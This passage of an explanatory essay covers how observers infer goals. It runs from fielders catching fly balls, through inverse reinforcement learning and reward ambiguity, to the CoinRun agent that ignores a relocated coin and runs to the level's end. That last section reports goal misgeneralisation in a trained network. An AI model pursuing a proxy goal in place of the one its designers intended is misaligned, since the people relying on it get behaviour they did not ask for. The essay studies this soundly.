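Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2014) found some support for the straight-line theory in a gymnasium experiment, reported in *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions*. Eleven skilled catchers ran for balls thrown in front of a wall of moving dots. The dots did not affect the ball, but they changed how it appeared to move against the background, much as the reading lamp warmed the thermostat's sensor without warming the room. The catchers ran more forward at first and then to the side when the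 dots moved sideways with the ball, and more to the side first when the dots moved the other way. The researchers had predicted this by assuming that fielders judge the direction of the ball's image against the background and keep it constant. But a fielder who used the ball's apparent motion to predict its landing point could be misled in the same way.

### Changing the flight in mid-air

A pop-up, a ball hit almost straight up, may have so much backspin that it loses nearly all its horizontal speed on the way up and regains it on the way down. Its path can even contain a loop. McBeath and colleagues calculated that a fielder using Chapman's strategy would run back and forth under such a ball, and former professional players said this matched their experience. This is only weak evidence for Chapman's theory, because a fielder who predicted the landing point by assuming an ordinary flight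 would also make mistakes.

Virtual reality lets researchers choose the disturbance. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. According to Brown University, the participants were eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams. Each wore a headset and ran freely in a space 40 feet (about 12 metres) square while the researchers recorded head and glove positions.

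A sudden change in the ball's vertical motion should affect the run differently under each theory. Fielders who had settled on a landing point early should keep running towards it. Fielders who cancel optical acceleration should change their forward or backward speed but need not change their sideways running. Fielders who keep the ball's image on a straight line should change their sideways running too, because the image stays on the line only if its upward and sideways movements change together.

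The players ran forward or back to cancel the optical acceleration. Fink and colleagues concluded that the results fitted Chapman's theory and contradicted both the straight-line theory and prediction. Mays's catch is still hard to explain with Chapman's theory, because a fielder cannot cancel the optical acceleration of a ball she is not watching. Brown University suggests that Mays may have had some luck, and notes that fielders rarely turn their backs on the ball.

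### Footballers and the ball that flew straight

McLeod, Reed and colleagues (2008), in *How soccer players head the ball*, had used a similar disturbance in football. In their first experiment, two experienced amateur footballers each made 480 attempts to head a virtual ball launched from about 20 metres away. The ball always came straight at them, and they had to move up to 1.2 metres forward or back. On half the trials it followed a natural path throughout. On the other half, between 1.25 and 1.75 seconds after launch, it switched to a straight line at constant speed, which brought it to the same place at the same time as the natural path would have.

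The players therefore had no reason to change their run, but the switch changed what they saw. If a player and a ball both approach their meeting point at constant speed, the player sees the ball at a constant angle, so the elevation angle stopped rising. To keep it rising, a player would have had to accelerate forward, which would have carried him too far.

Both players did this. Their movements on the two kinds of trial were alike until about 300 milliseconds after the switch, roughly one reaction time. Then they accelerated forward, whether they had been moving forward or back, and the elevation angle began to rise again. They met the straight-flying balls an average of 14.5 centimetres further forward. They also missed more of them. One player's success rate fell from 75 to 66 per cent and the other's from 74 to 57.

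In the second experiment, four players faced balls that went 1 to 2.5 metres to their right. They did not need to move forward or back. After 1.5 seconds, the ball sometimes sped up or slowed down but kept to the same path through the air. About 300 milliseconds later, the players moved back if it had sped up and forward if it had slowed down. Both movements opposed the change in how fast the elevation angle was rising.

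The straight-line theory did badly in this experiment. The ball's image followed a straight line in only three of the 12 combinations of four players and three landing places, all with the most distant landing place. One player let the ball stay to his side, while others got slightly ahead of it or kept roughly in line. McLeod and colleagues had found the same pattern in a larger study of catching, in which everyone used the same strategy for moving forward and back but differed in how they moved sideways. Keeping the image on a straight line may be one sideways strategy among several.

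The experiments are also strong evidence against the idea that players pick a landing place early and ignore the rest of the flight, but weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising their prediction. Just after the switch in the first experiment, the ball is dropping more steeply than it would on the natural path. A player who assumed gravity would keep bending its path would expect it to land short, and run forward. In the second experiment, a ball that slows down should land short and one that speeds up should carry further. In both experiments, then, players who kept revising their prediction would run the same way as players using acceleration cancellation. McLeod and colleagues accepted that other feedback theories might predict the forward run if players assume a parabolic flight, but replied that many such theories may turn out to be equivalent to their own.

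### Acceleration or velocity?

If fielders use feedback from the ball's movement in their field of view, we still need to know which aspect of that movement they regulate. Marken proposed in 2001 that they regulate optical velocity, which would mean they don't have to sense acceleration, a harder task. In his simulation, a fielder who regulates the upward and sideways velocities of the ball's image reaches the ball.

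How much this differs from Chapman's theory depends on the reference value. Suppose a fielder always tries to see tan α rise by a quarter each second. If she stands 45 metres away, the ball in the table comes straight to her, and she sees tan α rise by a third each second. To see it rise by only a quarter, she would have to start 60 metres away, so she would begin by running backwards even though she could catch the ball standing still.

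McLeod and colleagues have evidence against a fixed reference value of this kind. In their second experiment, players backed away when the ball sped up and its elevation angle began to rise at about 30 degrees per second, although they had not moved back earlier in the same flight, when the angle was rising faster. In the first experiment, the rate of rise to which players returned was higher when they ran back than when they ran forward. McLeod and colleagues concluded that players remember how the rate has changed during the flight and try to keep it on that course.

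This result is also a problem for the simplest version of acceleration cancellation. Once the ball was flying straight, a player who kept a constant speed would have seen a constant angle and therefore no optical acceleration. If players responded only to the acceleration at each moment, they would have had nothing to correct after the initial jump, but they made the angle rise again.

A controller that adds up acceleration over the whole flight would do the same. The accumulated acceleration is the present velocity minus the starting velocity, so cancelling it is the same as regulating velocity with the starting velocity as the reference value. As with the two descriptions of breathing at high altitude, no record of the run could distinguish the two controllers.

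Targets that keep changing course offer another test. In 2013 Shaffer, Marken and two colleagues had people chase toy helicopters. Wang and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of the straight-line theory, cite the study as support for a segmented version of that theory, in which the runner starts a new straight line after each sharp turn. If the results also fit the segmented version, they are hardly clear evidence for the velocity theory. But any smooth curve looks straight when cut into short enough pieces, so the segmented version needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when a new segment begins.

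### Predictions that the fielder keeps revising

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model of a fielder who continually revises her prediction. It estimates the flight time from what she can see and two things she might know, the ball's size *s* and the strength of gravity *g*. At launch the estimate is

*T* = 2*s*α′/(*g*θ)

where α′ is the rate at which the elevation angle rises and θ is the angle that the ball takes up in her field of view. Dividing *s* by θ gives the ball's distance. Multiplying this by α′ gives its upward speed, and twice the upward speed divided by *g* is the time it will stay in the air. With the flight time and the ball's horizontal speed, the model can estimate where the ball will land. It then runs to reduce the distance between that place and itself. This is still a feedback loop, but the candidate variable is now the fielder's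 estimated distance from the landing point.

To separate this model from acceleration cancellation, Aguado and López-Moliner changed gravity in virtual reality. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger than normal, a ball must be launched upwards 10 per cent faster to stay in the air for 3.5 seconds. A fielder who assumed Earth's gravity would expect it to stay up for 3.85 seconds, so she would expect a ball launched 40 metres away to travel about 4 metres farther than it does.

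Twelve people took part, and the analysis included 11. Each made 900 runs towards balls that landed 3 metres from their starting position, in various directions. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger, and the size of the ball varied by the same proportions. In stronger gravity, people's paths bent further away from the ball. The prediction model produced this pattern, but the acceleration model did not, even after the researchers gave it more adjustable parameters.

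The effect was much smaller than if people had relied on Earth's gravity alone. The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of 19 per cent and the simulated gravity 81 per cent. In the strong-gravity condition, this weighting makes the estimated flight time only about 2 per cent too long and puts the landing point about 0.7 metres too far back. The two models' overall fits were also close. The prediction model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in people's velocity both sideways and in depth, and the acceleration model for 94 and 96 per cent respectively. As in Marken's comparison of distance and angle, the pattern of errors that only one model reproduced is more useful evidence than the overall fit.

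But the task may have encouraged prediction. The ball vanished after 90 per cent of its flight, and participants had to keep heading for the landing place and press a button when they thought the ball had arrived. They got no feedback. The running paths also barely changed with the size of the ball, which gives little support to the model's use of known ball size. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people may have seen the ball's actual size.

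They also argue that under normal gravity their model is almost indistinguishable from acceleration cancellation, and that this holds for the experiment by Fink and colleagues. If so, that experiment refuted only the idea that fielders make a single prediction at the start. But the article contains no simulation of the altered flights, so the argument is incomplete.

It now seems unlikely that fielders generally run to a predicted spot and wait there, or that they generally run so as to keep the ball's image on a straight line. Researchers still disagree about whether fielders respond directly to the ball's optical movement or to an estimate of the landing point that they keep revising. Fielders may do both at different times. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not use acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can reach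 a ball, so they must have some other information about where it is going. An experiment that changed both gravity and the ball's course in mid-flight, and let people complete their catches, would be a better test than either kind of change alone.

### A target or a by-product?

Suppose a fielder knows where the ball will land and runs there at a constant speed *c*, arriving when the ball does. If she is running back, her horizontal distance from the ball is (*u* − *c*)(*T* − *t*), so tan α = *gt*/[2(*u* − *c*)]. As a side effect of her timing, tan α rises at a constant rate, as Chapman's theory predicts, even though she is paying no attention to it.

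Belousov, Neumann and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016). They treated catching as a decision problem for an agent that is uncertain about the state of the ball, and calculated the optimal policy, which is the best rule for choosing an action in each situation. According to the review *Computational elements of natural vision*, four strategies from the literature, including acceleration cancellation and the straight-line strategy, turned out to be optimal if the catcher has enough time to track the ball. The model does not observe or represent any of the angles these strategies are supposed to regulate. Its behaviour switches between reacting and predicting, depending on how long the task lasts compared with the agent's reaction time and how uncertain its observations are compared with the uncertainty in the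 ball's flight.

The calculation shows only that an optimal policy could produce the behaviour. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the model uses positions in space without explaining how a person would get them from what the eye sees. A real fielder needs some way to do that, and her nervous system might use the optical angles even if the reason they work is that they lead to good catches.

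An artificial neural network described by McLeod and colleagues illustrates how both accounts can be true. McLeod and Maass used simulated evolution to find networks that could intercept a ball, with feedback only on whether they had succeeded. The successful networks moved so that the elevation angle rose at a steadily decreasing rate. The researchers had selected the networks for interception, and the networks achieved it by steadily controlling the angle.

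Disturbing the variable can help to distinguish a target from a by-product, provided that the disturbance does not affect the supposed objective. The straight-flying footballs came close to meeting this condition, since they arrived at the same place and time as natural ones, and players missed headers because they restored the rise of the angle. Yet a player following a policy that was optimal for natural balls might make the same mistake, because they would take the switch as a sign that the ball was going to land short.

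Long practice with the altered balls might separate the two explanations. Players trying to meet the ball should gradually learn to ignore the switch, while players regulating only the angle should keep responding to it. But a fading response could also mean that the players had learned to regulate something else. In McLeod and colleagues' first experiment, the two footballers each faced 240 altered balls, with feedback after every attempt, and on average they still ran too far forward. The averages don't show whether they did so less by the end.

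## An agent on a small map: how many goals fit the same behaviour

The footballers in the virtual-reality experiments may have been regulating an angle, or following a policy that kept the angle steady as a by-product. Nobody can list every goal a real player might have. But for an artificial agent that can be in only two places, a few lines of algebra describe all of the infinitely many goals that fit its behaviour.

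Researchers who study such agents represent a goal as a reward function. A reward function is a target in the weaker sense, because it can predict an agent's choices without being stored inside the agent.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. These three make up the map. A reward function gives a number to each step, and a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, the agent's total is

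*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

At a discount of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and at 0.5 for about a thousandth. An optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward from every state. Regulation is a special case of this. For example, if the reward falls as a room's temperature moves away from 20 °C, an optimal agent controlling the heater behaves like a thermostat.

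Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind a given policy, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy for a given reward function. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Kalman raised a version of the problem in control theory in 1964. Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. Mathematical work on the problem often assumes that the observer knows the map and the agent's complete policy, so any remaining doubt about the reward isn't due to a shortage of data.

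A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns zero and is therefore optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Ng and Russell: a policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, the action it chooses is worth at least as much as each alternative. A reward of zero satisfies all of these inequalities because both sides are zero, and further observations only add inequalities of the same kind. Ng and Russell therefore chose, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That avoids the zero reward, but the preference for a wide margin is the researcher's and is not supported by the data.

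### Two rewards and one policy

Suppose the map has two states, A and B, and at each step the agent can stay or move to the other. Here are two reward functions for the agent.

| Step | *R* | *R*′ |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | −3.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 1.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 5 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, *R* and *R*′ both make it optimal to go to B and stay there. Yet *R* describes an agent that likes being in B, while *R*′ seems to describe one that hates going there and loves to leave.

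Under *R*, an agent that starts in A, goes to B and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Under *R*′, staying in B for ever is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9), or 15, so going there from A is worth −3.5 + 0.9 × 15, which is also 10. Staying in A is worth 0, and moving back and forth between A and B is worth about 5.3. For an agent already in B, leaving to collect the 5 and then returning to stay is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10, or 14, less than the 15 for staying.

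At a discount of 0.5, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. Under *R*, it is still best to go to B and stay, but under *R*′ it is now best to go to A and stay. Under *R*′, going from A to B and staying there is worth −3.5 + 0.5 × 3, or −2, so an agent in A does better to stay where it is. An agent in B gets 3 by staying and 5 by leaving.

### Why a new map does not help and a new horizon does

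*R*′ is *R* with an extra term. Give each state *s* a number *Φ*(*s*), called its potential, with *Φ*(A) = 0 and *Φ*(B) = −5. For a step from *s* to *s*′,

*R*′ = *R* + 0.9*Φ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

For the step from A to B, this gives 1 − 4.5 − 0 = −3.5, as in the table. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced such terms in 1999 and proved that they never change which policies are optimal on any map.

The extra term subtracts 4.5 from the agent's reward when it enters B and adds 5 at the next step. With a discount of 0.9, that later 5 is worth 4.5 on entry, so the two cancel. If the agent stays in B, the step adds 5 and subtracts another 4.5, which is why staying earns half a point more under *R*′ than under *R*. Over a whole journey these changes cancel, except for an extra 5 if the agent starts in B. The agent cannot change where it started, so the extra term gives it no reason to choose differently.

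This argument does not depend on how the agent gets from A to B. If half its attempts to move fail, the value of setting out from A falls to about 9.1 under both rewards. Adding walls, slippery floors or one-way doors cannot distinguish *R* from *R*′ either, as long as each step still earns the reward listed in the table.

Changing the discount does separate them, because the deposit earns interest at a rate that suits only one discount. At any other discount *γ*, *R*′ leads to the same choices as a reward of

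1 − 5(0.9 − *γ*)

for each step that ends in B. At 0.9 this is 1, at 0.7 it is zero, and at 0.5 it is −1. An observer who lowered the discount only to 0.8 would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that *R*′ was just *R* in disguise.

An experimenter usually cannot change an agent's discount directly, but can sometimes end the run at random. If an agent has a discount of 0.9, a four-in-nine chance that the run will end after each step has the same effect as lowering the discount to 0.5, provided the agent knows about the risk and assigns no value to the ending itself.

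### What a new map can reveal

Many other ambiguities do disappear when the map changes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most early research used a single fixed environment. Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose several environments. They set aside differences only of units, such as adding the same amount to every reward or counting rewards in cents instead of dollars, and asked whether experiments could remove the remaining ambiguities.

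In one example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square *y* is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Adding walls and observing the agent again can reveal that *y* is rewarding, and even how rewarding it is. In one layout, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

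An experimenter who could build any map would need few of them. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs. In each remaining state, they then let it choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability *α* and otherwise to the best. If the agent accepts whenever *α* is below 0.7 and refuses whenever it is above, the state's reward lies 30 per cent of the way from worst to best. A single map can test many states at once, so about 20 maps are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 1 per cent.

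Real experimenters have less freedom. In a simulation, Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value still averaged more than 5.

Amin and Singh assume that reward depends only on the state in which the agent arrives. This excludes *R*′, which gives −3.5 or 1.5 for arriving in B, depending on where the agent came from. The assumption is reasonable if we already know that the agent cares only about where it arrives, but otherwise it rules out, without evidence, an agent that also cares how it got there.

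Cao and colleagues studied agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. Such an agent reveals more about its rewards than one that always chooses the best action, because the frequencies of its choices show how much better one action is than another. If every reward were zero, for instance, it would choose every action equally often. But its behaviour on a single map still doesn't fully determine its rewards. The two-state map has four rewards, one for each action in each state, but only two independent frequencies, so two numbers remain free. In general, one number remains free for every state.

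They proved that observing the agent at two discounts, or on two maps that differ enough, normally determines the reward up to an added constant. On the two-state map, discounts of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough. They also warn that if the two settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

They attach rewards to actions, while the table attaches them to journeys, which is why their result about maps seems to contradict what happened with *R* and *R*′. Suppose the agent moves by pressing a button that works only one time in five. If *R*′ rewards journeys, the agent still goes to B and stays. If it rewards presses, an agent in B gets 5 each time it presses "move", whether or not the button works, so it keeps pressing. An agent in A stays there, because each press gives −3.5 and will probably fail. An agent with *R* would go to B and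 stay in either case, so the faulty button distinguishes the two rewards only if they are attached to presses.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sets out which ambiguities about an agent's reward each kind of data leaves. One ambiguity arises when outcomes are random. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, a reward of 2 for B and nothing for A has the same average as a reward of 1 for either, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward behaves the same way under both. If the probability of B rises to 0.9, the averages become 1.8 and 1, and the agent's behaviour may differ.

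| What the behaviour of an optimal agent leaves open | Can a different map settle it? | Can a different discount settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reward is zero everywhere | No | No |
| A constant added to every reward | No | No |
| The units of the reward | No | No |
| A potential term, as in *R*′ | Only if rewards attach to actions or states | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| How reward is divided between chance outcomes | Yes | No |
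| The rewards of places the agent has had no reason to visit | Yes | Sometimes |

Because of the ambiguity about chance, a reward inferred in one environment may not transfer to another. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a new map changes the probabilities of where some actions lead, then whatever average values we choose for those actions, some reward function produces them on the new map and still fits all the old behaviour. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends. It describes the worst case, so a particular guess may still transfer well, but the old data cannot guarantee it.

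### If the agent may be making mistakes

All these results assume that the agent is optimal, or errs in a way the observer already knows. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without knowing how well the agent plans. In the paper, a "planner" is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases. The observer can tell only which combinations of planner and reward would produce the agent's behaviour. On the two-state map at a discount of 0.9, several combinations lead the agent to go to B and stay.

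| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the policy with the highest total | *R*, or *R*′ |
| Chooses the policy with the lowest total | −*R*, which takes away 1 for each step that ends in B |
| Chooses whichever action pays least at the next step | *R*′ |
| Goes to B and stays, whatever the reward | Anything, including zero |

For any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner may ignore the reward. Observing the agent on more maps does not solve the problem, because a planner that perfectly maximises *R* and one that perfectly minimises −*R* make the same choices on every map and at every discount factor.

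When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy in one short step, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Another short step turns the policy into a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, so this empty explanation is nearly as simple as the simplest one. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes a short instruction, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

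They also conjectured that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the empty one. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a human planner would have to include the size of each such bias.

The conjecture is open to doubt, at least for engineered systems. The shortest description of how a chess program plays in every position is probably its search method together with its rule for scoring positions. The reasonable explanation would then be about as simple as the empty one. Simplicity could not decide between them if they were equally short, but even a small difference could strongly favour one, because the usual way of weighting programs by length gives an explanation that is ten bits longer about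 a thousandth of the weight. Which explanation is longer depends on the programming language, however, and nobody has settled which language to use.

Explanations that always predict the same behaviour are equally good for an onlooker who only wants to predict, but not for anyone who wants to help. An assistant that took −*R* to be the agent's reward would try to keep the agent out of B. The explanations also predict different behaviour if somebody replaced the planner with a better one and left the reward alone. Observing an agent that has more time to think is not an equivalent test, because a perverse planner with more time might just become more thoroughly perverse.

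Asking the agent what it wants does not solve the problem, because its answers are also behaviour, and a perverse planner would give perverse answers. It may be more useful to study the planner on tasks where the goal is known, as Powers did when he told volunteers what to hold steady, and then use what one learns to infer unknown goals. This assumes that people do as they are told and that they plan in the same way on other tasks. The first assumption failed for Marken's volunteer with the disks, who was regulating something slightly different from what the instruction named.

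Appealing to evolution or training to support *R* over −*R* has a similar weakness. A creature that reliably got the opposite of what it needed would soon die, but this supports *R* only if the creature's goals match what selection favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals do not match what evolution selected for.

People nevertheless often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone, and hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest. This seems right, and experimenters already rely on such assumptions. Physiologists, for example, do not seriously consider that the body might be trying to suffocate and failing. Evidence about mechanism also helps, because knowing the sensor and the response rules out some strange planners. The theorem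 concerns an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity, and most observers have more information than that.

### Does there have to be a goal?

The writer Scott Alexander imagined a robot that scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue. An onlooker would say that it is trying to rid the world of blue things, but in Alexander's view it has no goal of minimising blue and is only running its program. If somebody fits a colour-inverting lens to the camera, the robot shoots at objects of another colour instead of blue ones, and it would not remove the lens even if it had an arm.

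The lens experiment resembles the lamp beside the thermostat, because it changes what the robot senses without changing the objects in the room. It shows that the robot does not regulate the number of blue objects, but leaves open whether it regulates the amount of blue in the camera image. As long as the laser destroys what it hits, the robot keeps that amount near zero and cancels the disturbance from each new blue object. It keeps firing at a blue object that the laser cannot destroy, but a thermostat with a broken heater also keeps calling for heat. Whether to call this a goal is partly a matter of definition. In practice, the robot differs from a person who wanted less blue in view, because the person would try something else when the laser failed.

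The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) asked which systems can be treated this way. They model an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer may then attribute to the system any imagined environment and definition of success for which its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

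Every system passes the test, and a system is the only optimal one for some environment and goal exactly when its behaviour involves no randomness, as the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also reports. A falling stone qualifies, because we can always suppose that the system believes it must do exactly what it does or fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, and acknowledge that their framework cannot yet be used to tell which attributions are better.

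One of their examples also shows how an observer can confuse an agent's beliefs with its goals. An agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step but cannot tell whether it has. If it has succeeded, it is in a room where pressing the left button would bring a second success. If it has failed, it is in an identical-looking room where only the right button works. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should always press the right button, since the left one could help only if it had already succeeded. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible would conclude that it was badly wrong about which room it was probably in.

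If some goal fits any behaviour, it is more informative to ask whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues used this criterion to define agents in 2022. On the two-state map, an experimenter could swap the buttons for "stay" and "move". An agent that cared about being in B would learn to press the other button there, whereas a system that had only acquired a habit would keep pressing the old button and leave B each time.

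The answer depends on how much of the system's history one includes. If somebody rewires a thermostat so that it cools the room when it should heat it, the thermostat drives the temperature away from the dial setting, but its manufacturer would have wired it differently for a cooler. Similarly, a trained network may keep pressing the wrong button after someone swaps the buttons, although training on the new buttons would have produced a different policy. A test on the finished network and a test that repeats the training may therefore give opposite results, and both can be correct.

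In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness that is roughly how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Goal-directedness is then a matter of degree, but the score depends on which goals the observer allows. If a goal may reward the button presses themselves, any consistent habit will score highly, so the observer has to decide beforehand which outcomes the goal can refer to.

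### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new may not require knowing its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far past behaviour can support such predictions. They begin with favourable assumptions. The observer can measure the outcome the agent is trying to maximise, the agent always takes the action it believes best, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where it was observed. Only its beliefs about other settings are unknown.

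In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which I will call treatment 0 and treatment 1. Of every 100 patients, 40 have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all 40 and treatment 0 for 20 of them. Among the other 60, each treatment works for 20. The system therefore chooses treatment 1, which works for 60 patients in all, compared with 40 for treatment 0. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them the blood pressure that only 40 in 100 had before.

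The earlier data do not show how the other 60 would respond at that level. The system may believe that treatment 1 would work for all of them or for none, and likewise for treatment 0. It could therefore expect 40 to 100 successes from treatment 1 and 20 to 80 from treatment 0. As a proportion of patients, its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues constructed two sets of beliefs that fit all the earlier data and lead to opposite decisions.

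The observer can rule out more if the new situation was already common. If treatment 1 still worked for everyone at that blood pressure and treatment 0 worked for only half of them, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of the original patients had that blood pressure. Watching the system in several settings also narrows the range of possibilities.

Weaker assumptions usually widen it:

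| What the observer assumes about the system | Range for the advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about the original patients; second drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but with beliefs that are only approximately correct | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Correct beliefs, but a goal that only partly matches the measured outcome | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Correct beliefs; no second drug, but 90 per cent of the new patients have that blood pressure | −0.55 to 1 |
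| Correct beliefs; something about the patients has changed, but nobody knows how | −1 to 1 |

A range from −1 to 1 means that the observer can learn nothing from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues proved that the range is always this wide when the nature of the change is completely unknown. The range for the 90 per cent case may be wider than necessary, because their formula for that kind of change is not exact.

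They also considered whether an observer could tell how the system regards its own decisions. Behaviour limits how much harm the system could believe it does. In the example, it may believe that anywhere from none to 20 per cent of the original patients would have been better off with treatment 0. The figure cannot be higher because treatment 1 works for all 40 patients with the given blood pressure and treatment 0 works for only 20 of the other 60. An observer can never conclude from behaviour that the system considers its decisions unfair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have fared differently, because a belief in perfect fairness fits any record of behaviour.

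The case of the partly matching goal matters most for trained systems, which may pursue something that only accompanied success during training, as one game-playing network did. The calculation assumes that when the measured outcome is good, it is also good by the system's own goal in at least 90 per cent of cases. The observer needs a source for that figure other than the system's choices. Without the figure, the range is again −1 to 1.

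## A game-playing network that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin at the far right. Touching a monster or lava ends the game, and only collecting the coin earns a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a test of whether an agent trained on some levels can play others. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always make new ones.

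Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The network received only the image on the screen, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places in the level. The agent still dodged the obstacles and went to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin and collected it only by accident.

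The researchers later adopted the name goal misgeneralisation for this kind of failure. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it reward in training. The reward here was specified correctly, since the agent had always earned it by getting the coin and never by reaching the end of the level.

### Why training could not reveal it

One reward function could give the agent a point for first touching the coin, and another for first reaching the right-hand end. Both give the same score on the training levels, so a perfect score is equally good evidence for either. Another million levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them. The usual test on levels the agent has never played would not have done so either, because the coin lay at the right-hand end of those too.

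As on Amin and Singh's grids, a different map can remove the ambiguity. Moving the coin is also a disturbance in Powers's sense. Putting the coin on a ledge halfway along the level should change the agent's route if the agent acts to close its distance to the coin, but not if it acts to reach the end.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to whether it is trying to get them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a program that moved or jumped to the right at random, whatever was on the screen, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from staying alive longer. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in full view behind it.

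### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent that misses the coin may simply have become incompetent in unfamiliar surroundings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, illustrates this with a change in image contrast that makes the agent play badly. In an earlier version of the same work, Koch and colleagues counted the levels in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end, because only the second kind of failure suggests a wrong goal.

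They then trained further agents with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. According to their graph, 2 per cent was enough to cut these failures to roughly a third. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins wherever they were.

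These results show that a network of this type can learn to recognise the coin and go to it. They are weaker evidence of what the first agent had learned, because training on different levels produces a different network.

Koch and colleagues also tried a formal way of telling a wrong goal from a lost skill, on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They calculated how probable a path would be if it came from an agent heading for some square, with occasional random moves. They compared this with how probable the path would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that chooses each move from what is directly in front. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that a path to the wrong square came from an agent, and about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random.

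The researchers built these paths to imitate each kind of failure, so the test provides no direct evidence about CoinRun. It might not have given a clear answer there anyway, because a device could follow the rule "always go right", which is also one of the main candidates for what the CoinRun agent was doing.

### The wall, the direction or the coin

The agent may have been heading for the end wall, or it may have learned to move right and avoid obstacles. It may also have been pursuing the coin but unable to recognise it except beside the wall. Any of these would make it run past a coin in the middle of a level.

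To test the first candidate, Koch and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after going through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and in every one it went through and kept moving right.

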